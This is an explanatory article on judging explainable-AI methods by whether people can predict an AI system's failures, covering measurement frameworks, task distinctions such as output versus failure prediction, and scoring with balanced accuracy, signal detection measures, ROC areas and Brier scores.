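# Judging explanations of AI systems by whether people can predict the system's failures

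## Explanations, mental models and the failure-prediction test

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who use, check or build them. Most modern systems store what they learn from data as millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read directly. Researchers have therefore developed methods that accompany a system's output with an explanation in a form people can take in, such as a coloured picture or a paragraph of reasons. One way to judge the quality of such an explanation is to check whether people who see it can predict when the system will go wrong.

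In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked paid online workers to predict when a visual question answering system, which answers free-form questions about pictures, would fail. In these trials, a worker saw a photograph, a question about it, such as "What color is the umbrella?", and a heat map whose bright colours marked the regions that carried most weight in the system's processing. The worker then had to say whether the system's answer would be right or wrong without seeing it. The researchers called this task failure prediction.

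The trial yields a criterion. An explanation is good to the extent that it raises people's accuracy in such trials above the accuracy of a control group who do the same trials without it. The difference is the explanation gain:

explanation gain = prediction score with the explanation − prediction score without it

Suppose that people with the heat map correctly predict whether the system will be right in 70 of 100 trials, and people without it do so in 64, a gain of six points. The 70 alone would mean little, because anyone can guess that a dark, blurred photograph will cause trouble, and if the system is nearly always right, people can score well by answering "right" every time. The gain can be zero, or negative if the explanation misleads people. It is also specific to the explanation, system, people and test items studied, so a heat map that helps radiologists with one classifier may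 not help shoppers with another.

The criterion is based on the assumption that people who use a system for a while form a mental model of it, a working picture of how it behaves and where it fails. A useful explanation should improve that picture, and a better picture should lead to better predictions.

### Kinds of explanation

*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes local explanations of a single decision from global explanations of how the system works in general. Most explanations that researchers have put through prediction tests are local.

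The usual explanation for images is a saliency map, a picture marking the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. One way to make it is occlusion, in which software covers one region at a time, reruns the model, and marks the regions that change the output most when covered. An attention map displays weights that some networks compute as part of their own processing. These weights set how much each image region or each word of the question contributes to later steps. Grad-CAM, a technique from 2017, doesn't need such built-in weights. It calculates how strongly the score for one possible answer responds to the patterns detected in a late layer of the network, then combines those patterns into a coarse heat map. Chandrasekaran and colleagues computed this map for whichever answer their system rated most probable.

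Saliency maps are a special case of feature attribution, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. LIME, a well-known feature attribution method published in 2016 by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, works on text and tables as well as images. It makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a much simpler model to the results. The simple model's weights serve as the explanation. LIME doesn't use the original model's internals, so it works on any system that accepts inputs and returns outputs.

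A confidence display, which is cruder, shows the probabilities that the model assigns to its leading answers, often as a bar chart. In the visual question answering trials, the chart had five bars and no labels, since labels would have given the answers away. The display shows how sure the system is but not why, though for someone who wants to predict failures, knowing how sure it is may be more useful.

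Language models can produce explanations in prose. In chain-of-thought text, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. A model can also be asked for its reasons after it has answered. Both kinds of text are model output, not a direct reading of the computation, so they may not be very faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. Both also tend to contain or hint at the answer, so an experimenter who wants to hide it has to attach these texts to practice examples and test people on different ones.

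### Six things to measure

Designers of explanation methods have often not checked whether the methods help anyone. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues describe projects that start from an assertion about good explanations (for example, that they should be simple) and build software based on it, without evidence that the assertion is justified or that the software is effective.

The most widely used attempt to fix this is *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), revised for journal publication as *Measures for explainable AI* (2023). It sets out six things to measure.

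| Measure | Who supplies the data | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Researchers who did not build the system | Seven yes-or-no questions |
| Explanation satisfaction | Users who have worked with the system | Agreement ratings from 1 to 5 |
| Mental model | Users | Prediction tasks, diagrams, interviews, thinking aloud |
| Curiosity | Users | Checklist of reasons for requesting an explanation |
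| Trust and reliance | Users | Ratings, repeated in the course of the session |
| Performance | Users and system together | Success and speed at the task |

A causal hypothesis connects most of the rows. Good and satisfying explanations should help users form a good mental model, which should lead to appropriate trust and better performance. Hoffman and colleagues present this as something to test, and they concede in the journal version that the diagram of the process is "deficient" as a psychological model.

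"Goodness" in this scheme is a narrow judgment of the explanation as a statement, made without watching anybody use it. Independent researchers read the explanation and answer yes or no to whether it helps them understand how the software works, is satisfying, is detailed enough, is complete enough, is actionable, and lets them know how reliable and how trustworthy the software is. No item concerns the particular cases in which the software fails. The approach is also slightly at odds with the same paper's remark that being an explanation is an interaction, which depends on what the user already knows and wants, rather than a property of statements.

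Satisfaction ratings take the user into account, but they measure only whether the user feels they have understood. In a small check of the rating scale, eight volunteers rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and phone navigation. Explanations that experts had written to be good averaged 42.75 points, while deliberately poor ones, which included some false statements, averaged 30.00. The ratings tracked quality to some degree, though with eight raters the difference was only marginally significant. But people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that a person may report satisfaction while holding a piecemeal or flawed understanding, and Mueller, Veinott and colleagues warn that extra explanatory material may make a system seem more trustworthy without making it better understood.

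Prediction tasks are one way to study a user's mental model. The experimenter presents test cases, and users predict what the system will do with each and say why. Hoffman and colleagues recommend the task as a "quick window" into the mental model, provided that the experimenter has a clear rationale for the choice of cases and that each prediction comes with a confidence rating and a free answer. In the free answer, the user justifies the prediction or considers what would have happened under other circumstances. If a test has two possible answers and an evenly balanced set of cases, someone who knows nothing about the system will be right about half the time, and a confidence rating helps to separate such guesses from knowledge. The free answers can reveal that someone predicted a failure correctly from a false theory, for example that the system "doesn't like" umbrellas, when in fact it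 reports the dominant colour of the whole scene. However, somebody has to read and code these answers, which is laborious. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review by Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues in the same research group, similarly advises that prediction tasks are promising for the study of mental models when interviews follow them.

The group does not regard prediction as sufficient evidence about a mental model. They advise using more than one method and cite older studies in support. In one, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were not correspondingly better at predicting it. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. The scheme treats prediction accuracy both as evidence of what someone understands and as a measure of performance. To measure performance, the experimenter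 scores the user's predictions for speed, hits, misses and false alarms, on both typical and atypical cases.

The failure-prediction criterion judges an explanation by its effect on people, which Hoffman and colleagues would classify under mental models, rather than by the goodness checklist. An explanation that helps people predict failures counts as good even if it is ugly and incomplete, and one that doesn't help counts as poor even if it gets seven ticks on the checklist. The criterion also narrows the prediction task, which in its original form asks people to predict what the system will output, not just whether it will fail. A set of slides by Hoffman (2019) had already listed "predictability" among the goodness criteria in the literature, alongside fidelity, completeness and succinctness, but a judge can tick that item without testing whether the explanation helps anyone predict anything.

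The criterion does not set a pass mark. Hoffman and colleagues distinguish a measure, which is a scale, from a metric, which is a threshold on that scale, and say that metrics "come from policy". A gain of six points might make an explanation worth providing in a cancer clinic but not in a photo-sorting app, and no experiment can settle whether it does.

### Why failures

A prediction test could use any aspect of a system's behaviour, but failures attracted special attention because users have most to lose from them. Hoffman and colleagues list questions that lead people to want an explanation, including "What do I do if it gets it wrong?" and "How do I avoid the failure modes?" A failure mode is a recurring way of going wrong, such as misreading every photograph taken against the light. They also suggest asking users in interviews to imagine circumstances in which the software might produce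 wrong answers or bad decisions.

Military funding also encouraged this work. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a four-year programme on explainable AI from May 2017, which produced much of the work on measurement described above. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a briefing for prospective bidders, paired users' questions about existing systems with what those users should be able to say after the programme. It paired "When do you fail?" with "I know when you fail", and did the same for success. Gunning described two sorts of user. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from software that sifts huge collections of images and video, and has to pick out the false alarms. An operator of autonomous vehicles has to decide which future missions to delegate to them. Because the operator decides before the vehicles act, recognising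 a mistake afterwards is too late.

The briefing's list of mental-model measures includes an assessment of the system's strengths and weaknesses and a "What will it do" prediction. A failure-prediction test combines the two by asking people to predict, case by case, whether the system will fail. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe the experimental conditions that followed: the system with explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a separate state-of-the-art system without explanations. Only comparisons within the same system isolate the gain from explanations, because a comparison with the separate system also reflects every other difference between the two.

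By the end of the programme, about 12,700 people had taken part in its user studies. One lesson, according to a presentation hosted by the National Academies, is that explanations are more helpful when an AI is incorrect and particularly valuable for edge cases. This is encouraging for judging explanations by whether people can predict failures, but the lesson is about helpfulness across many different tasks and doesn't measure whether people's predictions improved.

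Chatbots add a newer reason to test whether people can predict a system's failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 conversations between people and language models and found that in 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. When they replaced the original answers, which dated from about 2024, with answers from three current models, failures became much rarer, but the great majority of those that remained were still invisible in this way. Some users notice an error and simply leave, so silence does not prove that they missed it. Still, a system's owner cannot rely on users to report its failures, and users who know in advance where to be careful are better placed than those who have to catch each error as it occurs.

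Researchers who study the inside of models have begun to hold their own explanations to a related standard. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that an interpretation of a model should yield predictions of failures that existing tests have missed. In one of its examples, the evidence about a machine translation model supports two readings: the model uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or it represents gender directly. Both readings are reproducible. They differ only in their predictions for unfamiliar inputs, and those predictions decide which reading can guide a repair. The person making the predictions here is an expert with access to the model's internals rather than a crowd worker with a heat map, but the explanation has to meet much the same requirement.

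### Failure modes in plain words

The idea of telling people directly where a system fails is older than the DARPA programme. *Towards Transparent Systems* (Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh, 2014) proposed that a vision system should come with a "specification sheet", a short list of the conditions in which it tends to fail. A sheet for a face recogniser might list harsh lighting, faces turned away from the camera, or young women with a fringe.

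They generated the sheets automatically from the errors of two image classifiers. One identified 60 celebrities and was right about 55% of the time, and the other identified 37 animal species and was right about 40% of the time. Every image was labeled with simple attributes, such as "blonde hair" or "lives in forest". An algorithm grouped the misclassified images into clusters and, for each cluster, looked for a few attributes that distinguished it from the images the classifier got right. Those attributes, written as a phrase, became one entry on the sheet.

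Bansal and colleagues then calculated how well an ideal reader, who follows a sheet exactly and never misjudges an attribute, would predict failures. On a standard summary score that rewards both catching failures and avoiding false alarms, this reader reached 0.55 for faces and 0.71 for animals, compared with 0.45 and 0.61 for random guessing. The researchers also asked crowd workers to decide whether images fitted the descriptions. By majority vote, the workers were right 85% of the time for faces and 74% for animals, where chance was 50%. So the sheets contained real information about failures, and lay people could mostly apply the descriptions. But the workers were matching images to descriptions rather than predicting failures, so their success does not establish an explanation gain.

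The sheets also pose a problem for the criterion because their entries are correlations, as Bansal and colleagues acknowledge, and the attributes are not explicitly tied to how the classifier works. A sheet could produce a large explanation gain while leaving its reader with no idea why harsh lighting causes errors. Whether it would then count as a good explanation depends on whether explaining a system requires more than warning people about its failures.

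In *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, published the same year, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014) trained software called ALERT to predict the failures of several vision systems without a human reader. Farhadi and Parikh were again among the authors. Four years later, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, including Parikh, cited both papers and had people make the predictions.

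## Predicting failure, predicting outputs and recognising errors

Chandrasekaran and colleagues also gave some workers a different task, knowledge prediction, in which they picked the visual question answering system's exact answer from a list of its possible answers. Workers with no experience of the system scored 62.66% at predicting failures and 21.27% at predicting answers. The gap is weak evidence of how well they understood the system, because failure prediction had two options and knowledge prediction had up to 1,000.

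The literature often conflates predicting failures with predicting outputs or recognising errors. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) lists output prediction and failure prediction as separate ways to measure a mental model. Elsewhere, it uses "Model Failure Prediction" for studies in which users can already see the output and judge whether it is correct. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes an experiment with a "Failure Prediction problem" in which people predict the model's outputs.

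### Three functions and one photograph

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, introduced a notation that keeps the tasks apart. Let x be an input, such as a photograph. The function f maps each input to its true answer, and g maps it to the model's answer. The function z marks the model's errors:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), and z(x) = 0 otherwise.

A person has an approximation of each function: a belief about the right answer (f), an expectation of what the model will answer (g), and an expectation about whether it will be wrong (z). Tests of understanding measure how closely one of these approximations matches the actual function. After reviewing 32 studies with human participants, Chen and colleagues reported that every quantitative behavioural measure of understanding they knew of related to f, g or z. Their sorting of the studies is debatable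 in places. For example, they list the visual question answering study under g but not z, although participants answered direct questions about errors in one of its two tasks.

Suppose a classifier sorts photographs into dogs and wolves. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood on snow, so it learned to respond to the snow instead of the animal. In the simplest case, it answers "wolf" whenever there is snow and "dog" whenever there is not.

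| Photograph | f (truth) | g (model's answer) | z (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on snow | dog | wolf | 1 |
| Dog on grass | dog | dog | 0 |
| Wolf on snow | wolf | wolf | 0 |
| Wolf on grass | wolf | dog | 1 |

An experimenter could use a photograph of a husky on snow in at least seven tasks, each with or without an explanation.

| Task | What the person has | What the person must say | Right response |
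|---|---|---|---|
| Failure prediction | The photograph | z(x) | The model will be wrong |
| Output prediction | The photograph | g(x) | "Wolf" |
| Guessing the wrong answer | The photograph, on which the model fails | g(x), where z(x) = 1 | "Wolf" |
| Correctness judgement | The photograph and the answer "wolf" | z(x) | The answer is wrong |
| Counterfactual simulation | The photograph, the answer "wolf", and an edited copy with grass instead of snow | g of the edited copy | "Dog" |
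| Competence ranking | Experience of many cases | Which types of input have more errors | Huskies do worse than poodles |
| Diagnosis | The photograph, the answer, and the news that it is wrong | Why it is wrong and what would help | The snow misled the model, so crop the background |

The second task, predicting outputs, has the longest history. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, called it forward simulation and required people to simulate the model's output "regardless of the true output". Someone who answers "dog" because the animal is a dog is therefore doing the task wrong. Researchers still treat accuracy on this task as a proxy for understanding, for example in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), where participants predicted the decisions of a simulated AI.

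Guessing which wrong answer a model gave is output prediction scored only on the model's failures. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) gave an explanation of an incorrect prediction a positive score when a person who had seen the explanation guessed the same incorrect class.

### Which abilities entail which

A person who knows f(x) and can predict g(x) can predict failure by comparing the two. For example, someone who knows that the husky is a dog and expects the snow to make the model answer "wolf" can predict that the model will be wrong. People who always reason this way will predict failures at least as accurately as they predict outputs, because every correct output prediction gives them a correct failure prediction, and some incorrect ones do too. If the classifier could also answer "fox", someone who expected "fox" when the model answered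 "wolf" would be wrong about the output but right that the model would fail.

A person who can predict when a system will fail may still be unable to predict its output. For example, they may have noticed that a classifier often fails on snowy images without noticing which wrong labels it gives. If they also know the correct label, predicting a failure rules out only that label, which leaves 999 possibilities when the classifier has 1,000 labels.

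A classifier with only two possible answers can be wrong in only one way. Someone who knows that the husky is a dog and predicts a failure has also predicted the output "wolf", so for them predicting failures and predicting outputs are the same task. With two answers, any two of f(x), g(x) and z(x) determine the third. A study of such a classifier whose participants know the truth can therefore report one score as either failure prediction or output prediction, but its result may not carry over to a classifier with hundreds of answers.

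Two mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose someone takes the husky for a wolf and believes that snow makes the classifier answer "dog". This person correctly predicts a failure, despite being wrong about both the animal and the model. An experimenter can catch such cases by asking people what the animal is, what the classifier will answer and whether it will fail.

People can predict a system's outputs even where predicting its failures makes no sense. For their knowledge-prediction task, Chandrasekaran and colleagues paired questions with random photographs, and earlier research had found that the question is irrelevant to the photograph in about 79% of such pairs. If the question is "What color is the umbrella?" and there is no umbrella, neither f nor z has a value. The system still answers, and people can learn to predict its answer.

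When a system writes free text, people cannot predict its exact output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that explains that a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that its summary of an article on the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but cannot predict the wording. People can still predict failures, such as whether the summary will leave out the ceremony, but somebody first has to decide what counts as a failure, because there is no single correct summary for f to return. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts need substantial further work before they fit such systems.

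In *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), users of a system that recognises activities in videos predicted both its answer to a query and whether that answer would be correct. The second prediction could have been used to score how well users predict failures, but the researchers instead counted how often users expected a correct answer. That count measures response bias, a person's general readiness to call the system right or wrong. Neither the count nor users' success in predicting the system's answers differed significantly between users with accurate explanations, inaccurate explanations and none. Accurate explanations did help users assess results they could see, so an explanation can help with one of these tasks and have no detectable effect on another.

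### Shown and hidden outputs

Once people can see the model's answer, g(x), they no longer have to predict it, and the difficulty of spotting an error depends on whether they know the correct answer, f(x). Chen and colleagues distinguish emulation tasks, where people know the right answers and the model learns to imitate them, from discovery tasks, where people don't know the right answers. Recognising objects is an emulation task, while detecting fake reviews and predicting whether a defendant will reoffend are discovery tasks. Many tasks fall somewhere between the two.

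If an experimenter shows people the husky together with the answer "wolf", they can spot the error just by comparing the answer with the animal. They will score close to 100% whether they have an excellent saliency map, a useless one or none. The explanation gain will be near zero in every case, so the result can't be used to judge the explanation.

Some correctness judgements fall between the extremes. In one item from *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), a study of visual question answering, the question is how many gray objects are made of the same material as a big red ball, and the system's answer is 1. Checking this takes some care but no special knowledge, and a person who accepts a wrong count may not have looked closely.

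Fake reviews are different because the reader doesn't know who wrote them. Suppose a model labels a hotel review "fake" and a reader has to decide whether the label is wrong. Since there are only two labels, this is the same as deciding whether the review is genuine, which is the original task with the model's advice added. The judgement is hard, and an explanation might affect it, but the score depends on what the reader knows about reviews as well as about the model.

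Predicting failure is harder still when the label is hidden. With practice, the reader might learn that the model calls short, gushing reviews fake, and so predict its outputs well, but they would not know whether it is right about any particular gushing review. In object recognition, people who can predict the output can also predict failure, because they can identify the object themselves. Readers who cannot tell whether a review is fake can predict failure only if they have learned a direct sign of it, such as a type of review on which they have seen the model fail. Chen and colleagues prove theorems about how far explanations can help in these situations.

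An experimenter may also reveal the output by accident. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations make forward simulation trivial because they disclose the model's output. LIME, for instance, displays the predicted probability. Such label leakage gives away the answer without conveying how the system works. In a failure-prediction test with familiar objects, people who see the leaked output only have to judge whether it is correct, which is easy, so the explanation appears to improve their predictions greatly.

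It is still reasonable to show outputs during practice. A person who sees the husky labelled "wolf", and then a poodle on a ski slope labelled "wolf", may work out that the system treats snow as a sign of a wolf. Recognising those two errors is trivial, but the person can use what they learned from them to predict the outputs for later photographs, when the outputs are hidden.

### Counterfactual simulation

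Counterfactual simulation combines the two arrangements, because people see the model's output on one input and predict it on another. The term has two meanings, both still in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had people say what must change in an input for the model to give a desired output. For the husky, a good response would be "replace the snow with grass". Hase and Bansal edited the inputs themselves and had people predict the model's output on the edited version, because this is easier at scale than collecting creative responses. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), users alter an attribute to change the prediction, while *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follows Hase and Bansal. Here, the term means predicting the output on a changed input.

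In the later version, a person sees an input x, the model's answer g(x) and a changed input x′, and predicts the model's answer to x′, g(x′). The person does this either with or without e, the model's explanation of g(x).

Suppose a language model says that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader can infer that it will also answer "yes" when asked whether starfish swim, which completes the counterfactual simulation. A reader who knows that starfish crawl can also predict a failure, which again requires f.

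The same explanation does not help with the question of whether eagles can fly, and researchers differ in how they treat such cases. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) counts an input as unsimulatable if a person cannot infer the model's output on it. Hase and Bansal required a prediction for every input, so that explanations that apply to only a few inputs would have no advantage. A method that explains only a few cases, but explains them very well, could score high under the first rule and low under the second.

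### Ranking competence by type of input

A person may be unable to predict whether a model will fail on a particular input but still know which kinds of input it often gets wrong. Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, tested this kind of knowledge with two visual question answering systems. Participants worked through 25 blocks of four questions, one each about an action, an attribute, an object and a count. They saw the system's top five answers with their probabilities, and half the participants also saw attention maps. After each block, they ranked the four question types by how well the system seemed to perform on them.

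By the end, the correlation between people's rankings and the newer system's true ranking was 0.921 with attention maps and 0.611 without them. For the older system, the figures were 0.805 and 0.757, and the difference was not statistically significant. Each group had only ten people. They could all see the answers and mostly check them for themselves, so they could have learned much of the ranking by keeping a rough tally of errors.

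A correct ranking may also be of little use for predicting individual failures. In the notation above, a model's accuracy on a type of input is one minus the average of z over that type, and people can't tell from an average which cases go wrong. The newer system was weakest at counting but still got 60.14% of the counting questions right, so someone who knew only its accuracy on each type would do best in a failure-prediction test by predicting a correct answer every time.

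### Diagnosing a failure that has already happened

A person diagnosing a failure already knows that z(x) = 1. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), in *Explainable AI for System Failures*, showed 45 online workers twelve videos of a simulated household robot that stopped partway through moving an object. After each video, the workers identified the action that had failed and chose a remedy. One group received no explanation. A second read only which action had failed (for example, that the robot could not detect the object), and a third also read why (that something was blocking its view). Both kinds of explanation helped people identify the failed action, but those who read the reason were significantly better at choosing a remedy than the other two groups.

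In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), the same researchers recruited 80 people and excluded ten who had correctly diagnosed six failures without explanations. The others diagnosed twelve more failures in one of five conditions. The most effective explanations combined the reason for the failure with the last action the robot had completed. In a follow-up with 41 people, explanations generated by a neural network worked about as well as handwritten ones.

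These results are useful to anyone who has to get a stalled robot moving again. But the best explanations stated the cause that participants then had to identify, so part of the improvement may reflect reading comprehension. Participants never had to predict, before the robot set off, whether it would succeed. Each of the twelve failures also came with its own explanation, so the studies cannot show whether people learned anything that would help them anticipate the next one.

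## How to design and score a failure-prediction test

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is a poor score for failure prediction when failures are rare. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 items right, and two users predict whether it will get each item right or wrong. User A predicts "right" every time. User B predicts "wrong" for 8 of the 10 failures and 15 of the 90 successes, and "right" for the rest. User A has the higher accuracy, 90% to 83%, despite identifying none of the failures.

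| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Successes wrongly flagged (of 90) | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 83% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 82% |
| Cost of errors | 200 | 55 |

User A has the higher accuracy but predicts no failures. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures and the share of successes that a person predicts correctly. For User B, these shares are 80% and 83.3%. People who ignore the items get a balanced accuracy of 50% on average, whether they always answer "right", always answer "wrong" or toss a coin.

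Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of error fixed weights, which may not match their consequences. The last row of the table assigns a loss of 20 to each missed failure and 1 to each needless check. User A's ten misses then total 200, while User B's two misses and 15 needless checks total 55. B's total is lower than A's as long as a miss has more than about 1.9 times the weight of a needless check. The appropriate weights depend on where people use the system, so this score measures how useful someone's predictions are in one setting and is a weaker measure of how well they understand the system.

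### Discrimination and response bias

Signal detection theory separates response bias from discrimination, which is how well people tell two kinds of item apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists applications from memory tests to jury decisions. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study how human overseers detect AI errors. In a failure-prediction test, the hit rate (H) is the share of failures a person predicts, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of successes the person calls failures. For User B, H is 80% and F is 16.7%. Other studies define these terms differently. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a hit is accepting correct advice.

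According to the theory, each item arouses some degree of suspicion. Failures arouse more on average than correct answers do, but the two distributions overlap. The person answers "wrong" when suspicion exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Raising the hit rate while reducing the false-alarm rate requires separating the distributions better.

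The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The measure c locates the criterion relative to the neutral point where the distributions cross:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For User B, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.97) = 1.81, and c is 0.06. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell failures from successes. A positive c means the person leans towards answering "right", and a negative c means they lean towards "wrong".

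An explanation can change people's accuracy merely by shifting their response bias. Suppose that people without a heat map predict 50% of failures and wrongly flag 16% of successes, while people shown alarming heat maps predict 84% of failures and wrongly flag 50% of successes. In both groups, d′ is about 1, so the heat maps haven't made people better at telling failures from successes. But if 10 of 100 items are failures, the heat maps cut accuracy from 81% to 53%. If 50 are failures, accuracy stays at 67%, and if 90 are, it rises from 53% to 81%. The explanation gain can therefore be strongly negative, zero or strongly positive, depending on the share of failures in the test.

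Such a shift can still be useful. With ten failures and the penalties assumed above, it reduces the total penalty for errors from about 114 to 77. But telling people that the system makes many mistakes might have had the same effect, so the reduction is weak evidence that anyone learned how the system works from the heat maps.

d′ has its own limitations. It is independent of response bias only if both distributions are bell-shaped and have the same spread, and yes-or-no answers cannot show whether they do. It also cannot be calculated for User A, because z(0) is minus infinity. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, used simulations to compare two remedies and favoured adding half a trial to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct "right" answers). In those simulations, the remedy always made d′ too low, sometimes substantially.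 In the example here, however, it gives User A a d′ of 0.85, because half a trial is a larger share of 10 failures than of 90 successes. Someone who never looked at the items would appear to have some skill. With 50 failures and 50 successes, the same correction gives User A a d′ of exactly zero.

### Ratings and stated probabilities

People can also rate how likely each item is to fail, say from 1 ("certainly right") to 6 ("certainly wrong"). Each boundary between adjacent ratings is a criterion with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each criterion. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen success, with ties counted as half. An area of 0.5 means the ratings separate failures from successes no better than chance,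 and an area of 1 means they separate them perfectly.

The ROC area measures discrimination without depending on any one threshold, so it doesn't measure whether people would act on their suspicions. Someone who rates their suspicion of failure as 1 for every success and 2 for every failure has a perfect ROC area, but if asked for a yes-or-no answer, they might predict that the system would get every item right.

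If people state a probability of failure instead, the experimenter can compute the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both discrimination and calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match actual failure rates. When a well-calibrated person gives items a 30% probability of failure, the system fails on 30% of them.

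User A, who in effect always states 0%, has a Brier score of 0.10. If User B states 100% for the 23 flagged items and 0% for the rest, B scores 0.17, which is worse. If B instead states 35% for the flagged items and 3% for the rest, close to the true frequencies, the score falls to 0.072, although B's ability to tell failures from successes is unchanged. Someone who knows only the base rate and states 10% every time scores 0.09. When failures are rare, even a real improvement looks tiny unless the experimenter reports this benchmark beside the user's score.

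A practical advantage of the Brier score is that people get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) used a quadratic rule of this kind to rank contestants who judged how likely a picture was to show a cancerous blood cell.

### How many failures to include

User B's hit rate is based on ten failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 49% to 94%. The problem gets worse when the system fails less often. At a failure rate of 1%, an experimenter needs about 3,000 items to get 30 natural failures, and a hit rate of 50% would still be uncertain by about 18 points either way. At 20 seconds per item, one person would need nearly 17 hours. If 100 people share the work and see 30 items each, about three-quarters of them will see no failures. Language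 models could make all 3,000 predictions for little money, but they may not predict failures as people do.

Test designers usually oversample failures, often until they make up half the test. This increases statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect, but it also changes the base rate of failures that people see.

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Epping and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students classified blood cells after learning what share of them were cancerous. When the share was 10%, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and the miss rate fell as the share rose. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which misses became four times as common when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Similarly, *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people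 detected more of an automated system's failures when the system was less reliable. The people in all these studies were looking for something in front of them rather than predicting a hidden output, so the size of the effect on failure prediction is uncertain.

A d′ measured in a balanced test may not hold in ordinary use, where failures are rare, because a low base rate may affect discrimination as well as the criterion. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), participants searched for a letter T among Ls, and a T was present in 10% of trials. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials, all with a T and with feedback, participants found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the researchers interpreted the change as a gain in discrimination. Their later experiments suggest that participants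 came to think of the targets as more common and directed their search towards them. Detection improved mainly for the kind of target that appeared often in the extra trials.

By analogy, people in a balanced test may look harder for signs of failure than they would with a reliable system, and they may look mainly for the failure modes that the experimenter oversampled. One check is to vary the base rate and see whether d′ stays the same. *Represented but misread* (2026) used this check on language models that judged whether texts were AI-written. The models were first told that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written.

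Evaluators should also convert results from a balanced test to the failure rate in ordinary use. Suppose User B has the same hit rate and false-alarm rate with a system that fails on 1% of items. Among 3,000 items, B would predict 24 of the 30 failures and raise 495 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct. At the costs assumed above, B's errors would total 615, slightly more than the 600 for User A, who never flags anything. B's predictions, which were useful at a 10% failure rate, are therefore slightly worse than none at 1%, unless B becomes more reluctant to say "wrong".

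### Control groups, practice and pay

The control group should see the same items as the explanation group, with the same practice and the same information about the system's overall accuracy. Hase and Bansal pointed out that no earlier evaluation had compared explained examples with the same examples left unexplained. Without that comparison, the explanation gain includes whatever people learn from watching the system work. Reading explanations may also make people look at each item for longer. A third group with sham explanations, such as heat maps taken from other images, can show how much of the gain comes from this extra attention.

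During practice, people predict an outcome and then see what the system did, so they can form a mental model of it. The mix of practice items also affects their response bias. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a medical image-labelling platform, where images with feedback were mixed in among images without it. Cancerous cells always made up 20% of the images without feedback, but either 20% or 50% of those with feedback. When 20% of the feedback images were cancerous, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. When 50% were, they missed fewer and raised more false alarms. Filling the practice session with instructive failures may therefore make people quicker to predict failure in the test, so the proportion of failures in practice needs to be the same in every condition.

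Explanations can appear during practice, during the test or both. If they appear only during practice, the test measures whether people learned something they can apply to new cases, and the explanations can reveal the system's output. If they appear during the test, it measures whether the explanation of a case helps people predict failure in that case, and the explanation must not reveal the output. A heat map that looks scattered whenever the system is likely to fail might be helpful if people see it during the test but useless if they see it only during practice.

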